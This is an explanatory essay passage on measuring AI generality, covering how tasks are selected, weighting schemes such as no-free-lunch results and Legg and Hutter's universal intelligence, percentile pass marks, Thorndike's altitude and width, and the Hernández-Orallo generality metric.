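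But someone still has to decide how high a task must rate to count as calling for intelligence. A typical GSM8K item rates 2 for quantitative reasoning, while a hard olympiad item rates about 4, so both count if the minimum is 1, but only the olympiad item counts if it is 3. Someone also has to decide whether knowledge should count, since an item might require a lot of chemistry and hardly any reasoning. A critic can see these choices and change them without rating every item again. Other researchers have begun to use the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a study of AI systems' tendencies, describes each prompt by its levels on the 18 scales.

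### Why sorting based on people misleads for machines

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at board games, but very hard to make them match a small child at seeing and moving. He explained this pattern, which became known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

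Psychologists had a good reason to leave such skills out of their tests. Lewis Terman, in the same symposium as Thorndike, observed that people of very low and very high intelligence see, hear, balance a bicycle and steer a car about equally well. A test meant to rank people gains little from tasks on which they hardly differ. The correlation method has the same bias, because if everyone passes a task, there is no difference in success to compare with a test score. When Thorndike and colleagues analyzed the 99 reading and vocabulary tasks, they excluded those that more than 95 percent of pupils passed.

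Selecting only tasks on which people differ becomes a problem when someone uses those tasks to compare a machine with people. Folding a shirt is left out because nearly every adult can do it, not because it requires little information processing. Leaving out the tasks that everyone finds easy will tend to overstate the abilities of a machine with the strengths and weaknesses Moravec described.

Abilities that go together in people also need not go together in machines. Hernández-Orallo warns in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that a classification drawn from people may therefore group two different abilities as one. Computers played chess better than any human by the late 1990s, but took about 20 more years to reach human level at Go, using a completely different approach. When he wrote, robots had been cleaning floors in people's homes for years, but none could properly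 clean a table full of objects, though nearly everyone who can clean a floor can do that too. Robots may have improved since.

Hernández-Orallo favours a list of 14 abilities drawn from human psychology, animal research and AI. The list separates two abilities if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. It includes handling objects and finding one's way around. ADeLe adapts only seven of the 14, chosen because they apply to language models. Its items are all text, so it has no scale for handling physical objects and can't correct the bias against tasks like laundry.

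Computing the correlations across machines instead of people doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues point out that factors extracted from a set of AI systems depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks the researchers included, and soon go out of date. A task could become more or less "intellectual" because a company released a new model.

### Striking off what machines can do

In 1921 Thorndike called multiplying two-digit numbers in one's head an "undoubtedly intellectual task". Hardly anyone now thinks a pocket calculator is intelligent because it can multiply. Once a machine could do a task, people have often decided that the task never required intelligence. AI researchers sometimes call this the "AI effect".

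If people also strike these tasks off the list, they change the measured coverage. Suppose a list has 100 equally weighted tasks, and a machine learns ten more of them each year. Every year, people remove the tasks that the machine could already do the year before. The numbers are invented:

| Year | Coverage of the original list | Coverage of the shrinking list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
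| 5 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| 9 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 10 | 100 of 100 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The machine improves at a steady rate, but its measured coverage of the shrinking list of tasks would rise slowly for years and then jump from 50 to 100 percent. If people removed each task as soon as the machine could do it, measured coverage would stay at zero until no tasks were left.

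Changing one's mind about whether a task requires intelligence can be reasonable. Someone who in 1990 expected a champion chess program to be good at many other things later learned that a narrow program could play at that level. That is a reason to treat chess as weaker evidence of general intelligence, but not to remove it from a list of things machines can do, because the machine still plays chess. It is sensible to keep the original list, with its date, and report a separate figure for the tasks people currently think require intelligence.

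Demand ratings should help here, since an item that rates 2 for quantitative reasoning still rates 2 after a machine has solved it. Zhou and colleagues argue that benchmark items can therefore remain informative even when the best systems score near the maximum. This works only if raters apply the scales consistently over time, and they may be tempted to lower a task's rating once it no longer impresses them.

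### Whether intelligence belongs to the task at all

All of these methods assume that the need for intelligence depends on the task. The strongest objection is that people can do the same task in very different ways, some of which take hardly any intelligence. On this view, intelligence is a property of how someone does a task, so we can't identify it by sorting tasks.

Three people can find 23 × 17 in different ways. One looks it up in a table of products. Another uses the school method, adding 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161 to get 391. A third notices that the numbers are 20 + 3 and 20 − 3, so the product is 20² − 3² = 400 − 9 = 391. A tester who sees only the answer can't tell which method was used. The item would qualify under Guttman's rule in all three cases. A rater who gave the item a level for quantitative reasoning would have to assume the person had no table.

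Thorndike and colleagues chose to ignore the difference. They set out to measure a person's available power to do intellectual tasks, whatever its origin, including schooling. This is reasonable for an employer who wants to know whether the work will get done, but less helpful to someone who wants to know what a success shows about the person or machine.

The objection is right about single items, but a varied set of items can often tell the methods apart. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, distinguishes solving one instance from having a policy that gives acceptable results for the whole task. The table gives the answer to 23 × 17, but it isn't a policy for multiplication. A complete table for two-digit numbers has 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries, and someone who relies on it can't answer 48,271 × 90,536.

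Changing the rules, unlike using longer numbers, lets a tester distinguish someone who understands why the school method works from someone who merely follows it. In base eight, each place is worth eight times the one to its right, so "23" means 2 × 8 + 3 = 19 and "17" means 8 + 7 = 15. Their product is 285, which is written "435" in base eight because 4 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 5 = 285. A person who applies the ordinary method without adapting it will still answer 391, which isn't a valid base-eight number because it contains a 9.

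| Way of multiplying | Two-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers | Base eight, after a short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a two-digit table | right | no answer | wrong |
| Following the school method by rote | right | right, apart from slips | wrong |
| Understanding why the method works | right | right, apart from slips | right, apart from slips |

ADeLe's Atypicality scale can help detect memorised answers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* describes atypicality as how uncommon a task is, or how unlikely an item is to have appeared in sources such as textbooks, tests or the internet. If a model does well on familiar items but badly on unfamiliar ones whose other demands are the same, it has probably memorised some of the answers. If it does almost as well on the unfamiliar items, memorisation is less likely to explain its success.

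A defender of the objection can always imagine a bigger table. A multiplication table for all pairs of five-digit numbers would have 8.1 billion entries, which a computer could store. For twenty-digit numbers it would need about 8 × 10³⁹ entries, far more than anyone could store. A machine that correctly multiplies randomly chosen twenty-digit numbers is therefore not looking up whole answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table for entire conversations, which raises the question of whether good answers could, in principle, prove intelligence.

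In practice, the harder problem is telling whether a machine understands a task or only has a set of prepared methods for it. If its makers have added a method for base-eight arithmetic, the tester has to find a variation they didn't expect, perhaps base seven or a number system with an unfamiliar way of carrying.

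## Deciding how much each task counts

With a pass mark of 80 percent, the household machine covers 20 percent of its list when tasks are weighted by hours and 60 percent when they are weighted by pay. Giving every task the same weight is also a choice. It is often sensible for a short list of human tasks, but it is useless for a list of every possible task, because then no system can score better than one that guesses.

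### Why every possible task cannot count equally

Suppose a system sees the first two bits of a three-bit string and has to guess the third. There are eight such strings, and we can treat each as a separate task:

000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111

A rule that repeats the second bit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and a rule that guesses the opposite is right for the other four. Each of the 16 possible rules is right exactly half the time, because every opening pair begins two strings, one ending in 0 and one in 1, and any guess is right for exactly one of them.

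Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove the same result for classification. A system sees the correct labels of some objects and guesses the rest. Averaged equally over all possible labellings, its error rate is (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of labels. That is 50 percent for two labels and 90 percent for ten, the same as random guessing. The examples don't help because, among the labellings that agree with them, each label is equally common for every remaining object. Under this equal weighting, even if the sky had been blue every day for a thousand years, it would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

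Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the best-known ones, which concern search. Imagine an algorithm looking for the highest point in a landscape by checking one location at a time. Most people would expect an algorithm that climbs hills to do better than one that descends them. Averaged over all possible landscapes, they do equally well:

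Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are any two algorithms, m is the number of different locations checked, d is the sequence of heights found, and the sum runs over every landscape f. Hill climbing works on real hills because nearby places tend to have similar heights. In most landscapes in the sum, knowing the height of one place doesn't help you predict the height of the next.

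Wolpert and Macready warned against generalizing from an algorithm's success on a few sample problems. But they also pointed out that their theorem can be read as a statement about what happens when every problem is equally likely. With other weights the tie can disappear. In the three-bit case, let the constant strings 000 and 111 count four times each, the alternating strings 010 and 101 twice, and the remaining four once:

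| Guess for the third bit | Equal weights | More weight on regular strings |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first bit | 4/8 (50%) | 12/16 (75%) |
| Same as the second bit | 4/8 (50%) | 10/16 (63%) |
| Always 0 | 4/8 (50%) | 8/16 (50%) |
| Opposite of the first bit | 4/8 (50%) | 4/16 (25%) |

Guessing the same as the first bit now beats all 15 other rules, because it picks the heavier string in every pair.

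Lattimore and Hutter note that unequal weights don't always break the tie. If the four strings that start with 0 counted three times each and the others once, every rule would still score 8/16. To break the tie, the weights have to favour some endings over others.

Leaving tasks off the list can also make some algorithms better than others on average, even if the remaining tasks count equally. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally weighted problems if and only if shuffling the values among the locations always produces a problem that is also in the set. Suppose one of three boxes contains a prize. If the list has one problem for each box, the order in which you open them makes no difference on average. If it includes only the problems with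 the prize in the first or second box, starting with the third wastes a turn. A list of human tasks is restricted in many such ways, so a system can do better than chance on it even with equal weights.

The unrestricted list of tasks is enormous even for small problems. Seven yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions that give a yes or no for each combination, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. Nearly all of them have no pattern. Listing a function's answers takes 128 bits, and fewer than one in a thousand functions have a description more than ten bits shorter than that. If all the functions count equally, almost the whole score therefore comes from tasks where there is nothing to learn.

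Lattimore and Hutter consider such tasks no more interesting than predicting coin flips. They prove that if simpler problems are more likely, some algorithm beats chance, though they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the stronger claim that a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from data that are simple, so the theorems may not limit machine learning in practice. This depends on the world being fairly regular, which the theorems don't address.

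### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that covers infinitely many tasks and gives more weight to simpler ones. They informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

An environment is anything that a system, called an agent, can interact with by taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. The rewards define the goal, so nobody has to explain it to the agent in words. The list includes every environment whose behaviour a computer program could simulate, including the odds of any chance events, as long as the total reward never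 exceeds 1.

The next term is the expected reward, V, the total the agent would collect on average in a given environment. Suppose the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the time, while always guessing two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices can change its guess and earn more.

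Each environment then gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length is called its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. The agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum over all environments:

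Υ(agent) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

This resembles coverage, except that the agent gets partial credit in place of a pass or fail.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity. This preference can sometimes lead to a wrong guess. For example, a player who has earned $10 in each of the last few rounds of a game by saying "yes" will sensibly say it again, not knowing that a "yes" in round 13 is fatal. The weights are meant to reward agents whose guesses are good on average.

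Here is a toy version with three environments and two agents. One agent is a perfect chess program, and the other is a simple learner that tends to repeat whatever has worked. All the numbers are invented.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Chess program's expected reward | Learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for pressing the left button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
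| Pays for alternating between two buttons | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The scores are

chess program: 0.1/4 + 0.1/16 + 1.0/1,024 ≈ 0.032

learner: 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 + 0/1,024 ≈ 0.238

With equal weights, the chess program would average 0.40 and the learner 0.37. Under the simplicity weights, the chess program scores about a seventh as much as the learner, and playing chess perfectly adds less than 0.001 to its score. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

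The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An environment with elaborate rules would have a low weight even if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

### Objections to the measure

Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, which the halting problem makes impossible in general. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Nobody can check a sequence of numbers for every possible pattern either, but defining "random" as "passes these ten tests" would be worse, since someone could build a patterned sequence that passes all ten.

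For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating many environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. A computable measure that also takes running time into account could replace Kolmogorov complexity. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already used such a measure for letter series. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12, because it interleaves two patterns. People have taken the test, with plausible results. But it only tests whether they can spot patterns, whereas Legg and Hutter want to test agents that act and see the consequences.

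A more serious objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The measure fixes the language by using a "reference machine", an idealized computer. Switching machines changes every program's length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two. But a constant number of bits becomes a factor in the weights, so a ten-bit translator can change a weight about a thousandfold. Suppose that, on another machine, chess takes 2 bits and the left-button environment takes 10. The chess program would now score about 0.256 and the learner about 0.013, reversing their ranking.

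*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how extreme this can get. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. But suppose it uses a different machine, with a very short program for an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. AIXI will then follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never finds out whether deviating would really end its rewards, because everything looks the same either way while it obeys. If the policy is bad enough, AIXI's score on the original measure is close to the minimum.

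They also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Suppose 99 percent of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action ends all reward and any other first action earns the maximum. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score as close to the top as you like with a suitable choice of reference machine.

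One reply is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they found the ranking of their simple example agents fairly stable under natural choices of machine. But nobody has satisfactorily defined "natural". Leike and Hutter consider requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Even that requirement might not rule out the bad cases. If AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, simulating the ordinary machine on the rigged one takes only about 10 extra bits.

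Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. Their proofs rule out a ranking that holds for every reference machine, but they don't show that switching between ordinary programming languages would change how real systems rank. Researchers could check this by repeating a test with several languages.

A third objection, raised in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), is that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of plain text. Any realistic simulation of translating a contract or comforting a friend would surely need far more, so these tasks would have almost no direct effect on the score.

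Legg and Hutter accept some of this. They say people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for information from human senses. They wanted a measure that doesn't favour humans. An agent that finds simple patterns quickly would probably be useful in many places, so the score is of interest, but it doesn't measure how much human work an agent can do.

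### Finite resources and unlimited tasks

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that a system with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks. If it spreads its energy over all of them, the amount for each approaches zero, and a system that concentrates on a finite set will do better on that set. They therefore reject as infeasible definitions of general AI that cover anything computable, including Legg and Hutter's, and they also deny that people are general.

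The argument works if the system divides its energy equally. With 100 units, ten tasks get 10 units each and a million tasks get 0.0001 each. But suppose the first task gets half the energy, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so that every task on an infinite list gets some. If each task needs at least 1 unit, the first six get enough and the seventh, with 0.78, doesn't. If the tasks' weights shrink in the same way, those six carry 63/64 of the total weight, so the system's coverage is about 98 percent even though it fails infinitely many tasks.

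So an agent with finite resources can still score well on an infinite list of tasks, but it can't be good at all of them if each task needs its own share of energy. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require success at every task, because it gives every agent a score, however limited the agent is.

The argument also assumes that energy spent on one task doesn't help with another, but a single method of addition works for every sum. How much tasks have in common therefore matters as much as how many there are. The argument also differs from the no free lunch theorem, although Goldfeder and colleagues present it as a restatement of that theorem. In the three-bit case with equal weights, unlimited energy wouldn't raise any rule above 50 percent, because there is no pattern to find. The energy argument applies even when every task has a pattern, provided the patterns are unrelated.

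Their conclusion is more convincing as advice about how to weight tasks. A finite system has to neglect some tasks, and equal weights penalize it as much for neglecting a pointless task as for neglecting a useful one. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of general AI partly by whether they cover anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Calling only some tasks "important" amounts to giving the others a weight of zero, and someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

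### Weights for lists of human tasks

The best weights for an ordinary list of human tasks depend on what you want to know. The table shows the household machine's coverage under five weighting schemes, all with a pass mark of 80 percent.

| Weight | Coverage | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per task | 50% | How many of the listed kinds of task can it do? |
| Equal per domain | 39% | How much of each broad area does it cover, on average? |
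| Time | 20% | What share of the hours goes to tasks it can do? |
| Frequency | 70% | How likely is the next task to be one it can do? |
| Pay | 60% | What share of the money would go to tasks it can do? |

The frequency figure assumes that in a month the household does arithmetic 30 times, folds laundry 10 times, comforts a friend 4 times, translates 3 times, plays chess twice and plans one trip. The tasks the machine passes account for 35 of those 50 occasions, or 70 percent. Most of the 35 are quick sums, so together they take up only 20 percent of the hours. A company that answers customers' questions might care most about frequency, while one deciding how many people to employ would care more about time.

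The domain figure uses three domains: arithmetic, chess and trip planning; translation and comforting a friend; and laundry. The machine passes two-thirds of the tasks in the first, half in the second and none in the third, which averages 39 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues also give their domains equal weight in their AGI score. Equal domain weights limit the effect of splitting tasks. Counting translation as five languages adds only 11 points, compared with 20 when each task has equal weight. But someone has to draw the boundaries between domains, and laundry now counts for a third of the total because it has a domain to itself.

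Pay is a natural choice of weight for studying the economy, but machines can change the weights. If the household machine made arithmetic and translation almost free, nobody would still pay $11 a month for them. That would leave $9 of the original $20, including $1 for chess, and the machine's coverage would fall from 60 to 11 percent even though its abilities had not changed. Comparing results over time therefore requires pay weights from a fixed date. Pay weights also undervalue unpaid work, such as comforting a friend.

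None of these schemes directly reflects how much harm a failure would do. Responding to a fire is very rare and takes little time, so weighting by time or frequency would give it a tiny weight. But a family choosing a machine to look after an elderly relative might reasonably give it more weight than all the arithmetic tasks combined.

*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) argues that any selection of test problems introduces some bias, and that we can sometimes compare two things without being able to put a number on either. If one machine passes everything another passes and at least one more task, it covers at least as much under any set of weights. This comparison can't rank the household machine and the laundry-folding machine, since each passes something the other fails. Publishing the result for each task along with the total lets readers apply their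 own weights.

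## Setting the pass mark and allowing for difficulty

The household machine plans 70 percent of trips acceptably, so it passes trip planning if the pass mark is 60 percent and fails if it is 80. The family can't tell from either result which trips will go wrong. The machine might plan every weekend away well and fail at every journey that needs three flights and a visa, in which case the family can learn which trips to plan themselves. Or it might fail at about three trips in ten whether they are easy or hard, and then the family has to check every plan.

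No pass mark can separate these two machines, because both do 70 percent of the items. To tell them apart, we need to know how difficult each item was. A fixed percentage also means different things for different tasks. Getting 80 percent of sums right would be poor for a bookkeeper, but picking the winner in 80 percent of evenly matched football games would be astonishing.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

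One way to make pass marks comparable is to tie them to what people can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, rate AI systems on depth, meaning how well they perform, and on breadth, meaning how wide a range of tasks they perform. The levels of depth, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarize them, are:

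| Level | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 percent of the people who have the relevant skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the same marks but calls level 4 "Exceptional".

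Narrow systems can rank high on this scale. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the original table, which lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso Narrow AI, and Apple's assistant Siri as Competent Narrow AI. The best language models of the time counted as Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. But a general system has to reach the mark on most tasks, so the systems of about 2024 were only Emerging. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that breadth has just two values here, narrow and general, and propose five.

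Using percentiles can reverse the results of a fixed pass mark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of professional translators do at least 97 percent of the translation items acceptably, and half of travel agents do at least 65 percent of the trip-planning items. The household machine, which scores 90 percent on translation and 70 percent on trip planning, would be Competent at planning trips but not at translating. With a fixed mark of 80 percent, it would pass translation and fail trip planning.

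Levels based on percentiles work less well for tasks that most skilled people do perfectly. If 60 percent of bookkeepers get every sum on a test right, the mark for Competent, Expert and Virtuoso is a perfect score. A machine that makes one mistake then falls from Virtuoso to below Competent. No machine can be Superhuman at the task, because nobody can beat a perfect score.

The higher marks also require testing many people. If researchers test 100 skilled adults drawn at random, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them is above the true 99th percentile. Testing enough people on hundreds of tasks would be expensive, and little of this work has been done. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, criticizes existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

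The requirement to reach the mark on "most" tasks also ignores how a machine does on the rest. If "most" means more than half, a machine that performs at the 99th percentile on 60 percent of tasks and can't do the others at all is a Virtuoso general system. A machine at the 45th percentile on every task isn't even Competent, though many employers would find it more useful. Percentiles also don't solve the original problem with trip planning, because two machines that each do 70 percent of the items get the same percentile whichever items they fail.

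### Thorndike's altitude, width and area

In their 1927 book, Thorndike and colleagues had already separated how hard the things are that a person can do from how many such things there are. They defined three measures:

- Altitude is the difficulty at which a person reaches a given rate of success, such as 50 percent.
- Width is the percentage of items the person gets right at one level of difficulty.
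- Area is the number of items the person can do on the whole list, or that number as a share of the list.

Area, expressed as a share, is much like coverage with equal weights, except that it counts individual items instead of marking each whole task as a pass or a fail.

All three measures need a scale of difficulty, which Thorndike and colleagues based on how many people succeeded. They gave 3,190 ninth-grade pupils sentences to complete, and 60 percent completed one of them while 30.5 percent completed another. If ability in the grade follows a bell curve, the first sentence is 0.25 standard deviations easier than one that half the pupils could complete, and the second is 0.51 harder, so they are 0.76 standard deviations apart in difficulty.

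They used this method to build 17 sets of items, labelled A to Q. Each set had ten items in each of four areas: completing sentences, arithmetic, vocabulary and understanding directions. A person passed by getting at least 20 of the 40 items right. Set A had a difficulty of 23. Set Q had a difficulty of 43, and only 23 percent of college graduates passed it. The zero of the scale was less secure because it depended on experts' opinions about what would take almost no intellect.

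Thorndike and colleagues describe two imaginary people with the same altitude but different widths. Here are their numbers of right answers out of 40 on the seven hardest sets:

| Set | K | L | M | N | O | P | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 39 | 36 | 29 | 20 | 17 | 11 | 6 | 158 |
| Second person | 30 | 28 | 27 | 20 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 129 |

Both people get exactly half the items right at set N, so that is their altitude, and both pass four of the seven sets. But the first person gets 56 percent of the 280 items right and the second only 46 percent. The difference is greatest on the easiest set, where their widths are 98 and 75 percent.

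Area is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on how many items exist at each level. In another invented example, a person does every item up to level 30 of 40 and a shrinking share of the items above that. These test results give an area of 83 percent of the list if each level has the same number of items, but 55 percent if the harder levels have many more items than the easier ones.

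Thorndike and colleagues suspected that the second case was closer to the truth. They found it hard to invent 500 very easy sentences that differed from one another, while the supply of hard ones seemed almost unlimited. They guessed there were at least a hundred times as many different items at level 40 as at level 20, but they never finished counting because they couldn't settle when two items were different. For example, asking how old John will be in three years is surely the same problem as asking about Tom, unless Tom is in the room and the question says he is five when everyone knows he is ten.

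If they were right about the numbers, a small gain in altitude can bring a large gain in area. They put the altitude of a child of six and a half at about 30 and that of a 21-year-old at about 36.5, only 22 percent higher, yet the adult can presumably do many times as many items. So one system could do ten times as many things as another even if the hardest things it can do are only modestly harder.

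### How altitude and width go together

Someone who can jump a six-foot bar can surely jump a five-foot one. Thorndike and colleagues warned that people might specialize in intellectual tasks, and so pass a harder set while failing an easier one. When they checked, only 4 of the 103 people who failed set P passed the harder set Q, and 9 of the 93 pupils who failed set K passed set L.

Thorndike and colleagues then compared people's altitudes with their total right answers on several sets, which is a measure of average width. In eight groups, ranging from adults with intellectual disabilities to university students, the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.99. They concluded that altitude and width had nearly the same causes, and suspected that both depended on the number of connections a person's nervous system could form.

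Correcting for unreliable measurement gave an average correlation of 1.03 in five of the groups, although a true correlation can't exceed 1. The correction divides the observed correlation by a figure for how consistently each test measures the same people, so the result is too high if the tests are more consistent than the researchers assumed. Thorndike and colleagues admitted "an element of insecurity" in the correction.

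A more basic problem with these correlations is that the university students' altitudes and widths both came from sets N, O, P and Q, with one harder set added for altitude. A lucky guess on any of those four sets would have raised both measures. Few people failed one set and passed a harder one, which is better evidence because the two sets have no items in common. It supports the narrower claim that people who can do hard verbal and numerical items can usually do most of the easier ones.

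Thorndike and colleagues expected a weaker relation if music and art replaced some of the verbal items. They also thought the importance of each measure depended on the skill. A person who draws well can usually draw a recognizable cow, so altitude captures most of what matters about drawing. Spelling a very hard word is weaker evidence that someone can spell the easy ones, so width matters more for spelling. The results don't show that machines will follow the human pattern, so it is useful to measure how closely a given system does.

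### Capability and generality

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose such a number. They start with two imaginary systems that each get 15 of 24 items right across six tasks. The first looks more general because it gets some items right in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But sorting the items by difficulty shows that the second does the easy items consistently and fails mainly on hard ones, while the first fails every item of one kind, however easy.

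They therefore define generality as how fully a system succeeds on everything up to its own level of difficulty. The calculation begins with a curve s(h), the proportion of items of difficulty h that the system gets right. Capability, written C here, is the area under this curve:

C = ∫ s(h) dh

A system that can do every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder has a capability of 5. Capability has the same units as difficulty, and it differs from the average score unless the test has equal numbers of items at evenly spaced difficulties.

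The next quantity, M, weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h × s(h) dh

Dividing M by C gives the average difficulty of the system's successes. If the system does everything up to difficulty C and nothing beyond it, this average is C/2. Any other system with the same capability has swapped some easier successes for harder ones, so its average is higher. The quantity 2M/C − C is therefore zero for the perfectly orderly system and positive for all others. Multiplying by C gives 2M − C², and taking the square root returns the result to units of difficulty:

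spread = √(2M − C²)

Generality is 1 divided by spread.

Take two systems on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10. The first does everything up to 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5, and M is 5²/2 = 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. The second does half the items at every level. Its capability is also 5, but M is 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. The table adds two more systems with the same capability:

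| System | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Success falls steadily from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Half the items at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised generality to compare tests with different scales. It is 1 for the first system in the table, 0 for the one that does half the items at every level, and −1 for the one that does only the hard items.

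High generality makes a system predictable. Someone who knows that the first system has a capability of 5 can tell whether it will succeed on any item whose difficulty they can measure. If two systems are perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

But generality in this sense differs from coverage. A machine that does everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder also has infinite generality, though it can do very little. Generality also doesn't show why a system fails. A machine that fails a quarter of the items at random has the same curve as one that always fails the quarter involving other people's feelings. The family could plan around the second machine's weakness if they knew about it, but they would have to look at the failed items to find it.

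### Tests on people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to new and existing data, partly to find out whether more capable individuals are less general, as one might expect if reaching a high level requires specializing.

In the largest test of individual people, 496 participants solved 23 mazes by finding a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. Difficulty depended on features such as the maze's size and the number of steps required. Normalised generality averaged 0.31, and about 13 percent of participants scored below zero, which means they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Some of them may have used a strategy, such as always heading for the nearest dots, that suited only certain mazes.

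The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03. With 496 people, the margin of error is about 0.09, so the two scores were not strongly related. However, 23 mazes give only a rough curve for each person, and errors in the individual scores could hide a weaker relation.

In the second test, 48 people and 12 programs predicted the next letter in a series from the C-Test or filled in a missing one. Two programs built to detect regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but lower generality than most people. They solved some difficult series of that kind but failed simple ones that followed other patterns. MagicHaskeller, which nobody had designed for letter series, was about average for a person on both measures. Programs that gave the same letter every time had low capability, and most also had low generality.

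Among the 48 people, those with higher capability tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36. With a group this small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. The comparison with programs shows that capability and generality don't always go together, but it can't show that programs are typically less general than people, because the result depends on which 12 programs the researchers picked. All 12 predate today's large language models.

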